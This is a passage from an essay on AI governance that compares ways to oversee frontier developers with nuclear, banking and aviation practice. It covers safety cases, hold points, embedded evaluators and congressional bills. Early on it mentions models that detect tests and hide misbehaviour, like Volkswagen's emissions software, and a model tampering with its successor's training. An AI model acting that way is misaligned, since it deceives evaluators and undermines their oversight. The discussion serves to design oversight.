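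A similar problem arose in the car industry in 2015, when US regulators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers had discovered the excess pollution by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to examine records of what models do in ordinary use. This would help with common faults, but it would come too late to prevent a single catastrophic action.

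Evaluators could measure how serious the problem is by planting faults. One team would train a model to misbehave in certain circumstances and hide the misbehavior during tests, and a second team would try to find the fault without knowing what it was. If the second team usually succeeded, evaluators would have more reason to trust test results. Engineers check leak detectors in much the same way, by releasing a known amount of gas.

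### Should control begin before release?

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst dangers may arise while the developer's own staff are using the model, for example if it tampers with its successor's training. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and testing the finished model cannot reveal these. Apollo Research, which itself evaluates AI models, says that some recent incidents began much earlier in development, so final tests could not have caught them.

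The nuclear industry offers a clear precedent, since operators need permission to build a plant as well as to run it. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced them for nuclear power in 1965. Aerospace engineers argue that an engine is safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and flight tests are only part of the evidence. Work on safety cases for AI has concentrated on release, so a developer may in effect argue that the model is safe because the tests found nothing wrong.

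Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and such cases are less useful when the risks are numerous and hard to model. A long safety case could also create false confidence, as the spreadsheets did at AB Specialty. Feakins and colleagues accept that a badly made safety case can become a rubber stamp. To prevent this, they propose starting the case at the beginning of development, when its findings can still change the design.

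The engineer in MIRI's essay goes further, saying that mature industries don't begin an operation if they can't guarantee its safety to the required level. By that standard, developers would have to stop before building AI smarter than people, which the engineer also favours. Companies are supposed to follow this rule, but they don't always. BP restarted a tower at Texas City with an instrument that its supervisors knew was faulty, and the engineer concedes that companies will try almost anything to avoid a shutdown.

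The main practical problem with early control is that a developer would have to apply for a licence before it knew what the model could do. Hold points would partly solve this. Operators of a new reactor raise its power in stages and run tests at each one, and a developer could similarly pause training each time the computing power used had doubled. If a run needs 800 units, the developer would test the model at 100, 200 and 400 units, and would get its first warning after an eighth of the work. But pauses cost money, and a dangerous ability could still appear between the last pause and the end of training.

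METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has already disagreed with Anthropic about a risk from internal use. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with the danger that AI models could greatly speed up AI research inside the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. A rule that applied only at release would give nobody outside the company a reason to examine this risk.

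To learn how much early controls would add, regulators could record whether each incident that developers report under the new state laws began in training, internal use or public use. If nearly all began in public use, controls at that stage would deserve most of the effort.

### Can outsiders check?

#### Oversight by the industry itself

Nuclear companies partly oversee one another. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the premise that one accident could ruin them all, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. INPO collects operating data from around the world and shares the lessons with its members. The premise seems sound, since the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to give up nuclear power.

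*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from voluntary initiatives in aviation and four from those in nuclear power. It concludes that industry groups have been key to improving safety in both sectors and could also be useful in AI, because they can call on developers' expertise and resources. Most of its recommendations are for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, but two are for national regulators.

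INPO has advantages that an AI equivalent would lack. Power companies in different regions seldom compete for the same customers, so they lose little by telling one another about a faulty valve. AI developers compete directly, and a full account of a model's dangerous behaviour might help a rival. A disaster at one developer might bring customers to the others instead of ruining them. INPO also works alongside the NRC, which can shut down a plant whose owner ignores its peers' advice.

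#### Inspectors who stay

The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and US bank supervisors assign permanent teams to the largest banks. Peter Wills proposes similar supervision for AI in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Supervisors would have the power to prohibit or delay the use of a model, or to order changes to it. Permanent teams suit a fast-moving industry because a model can change a lot between yearly audits. They also learn where to look for problems by following a company all year, and the company has less chance to prepare for them than for an inspection it expects.

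There are few enough frontier developers that a regulator could assign dedicated supervisors to each. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups. At that rate, five AI developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors, whereas checking the hazard analyses of American chemical sites would take about 360 specialists. The difficulty would be hiring people with the right skills, because the developers want to hire them too.

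Supervisors in permanent contact with a company may come to see things as the company does or hope to work there one day. Wills lists ways to limit this, including moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. Supervisors would also see mostly what the company chose to show them, but this is an even greater problem for auditors who visit once a year.

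#### Embedded evaluators

Developers have begun to give outsiders access without a law requiring it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team has six people, who use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive information.

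In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Critics doubt that this amounts to real oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic agrees that evaluators need independence and says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but social ties are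 harder to rule out than shareholdings.

METR's first results give some support to both sides. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which a captive evaluator would probably not have done. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers know what METR thinks but can't check most of its reasons. A government evaluator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full evidence and confirm or dispute METR's conclusions without revealing anything to competitors.

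Other possible safeguards in Ziosi and colleagues' review include a shared fund to pay for audits, evaluators drawn from a regulator's list and rotated between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings. A year or two of experience should also help settle the dispute. If embedded evaluators find problems the companies had missed or kept quiet about, and the companies then change their plans, voluntary access will have proved useful. If the reports mostly confirm what the companies had already announced, it will be hard to tell whether there were no other problems or the evaluators couldn't find them.

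#### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving outsiders legal powers over AI developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three such proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which makes it the closest of the three to the NRC's system of resident inspectors. These evaluators would be better placed to notice dangers in training and internal use than officials who review a model just before release.

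| Arrangement | Who decides that the checkers may enter | What can happen if they find a serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 auditors | The company, which chooses and pays them | The company may lose its certificate |
| METR at Anthropic | The company | METR can publish its conclusions, with redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | The company, within an agreed scope | They can publish, with redactions and possible delays |
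| NRC resident inspectors | The NRC | The NRC can order the plant to shut down |
| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act, if it passes | The government | The government can block the model |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and a developer that produces a new model every four months would have produced four more by then.
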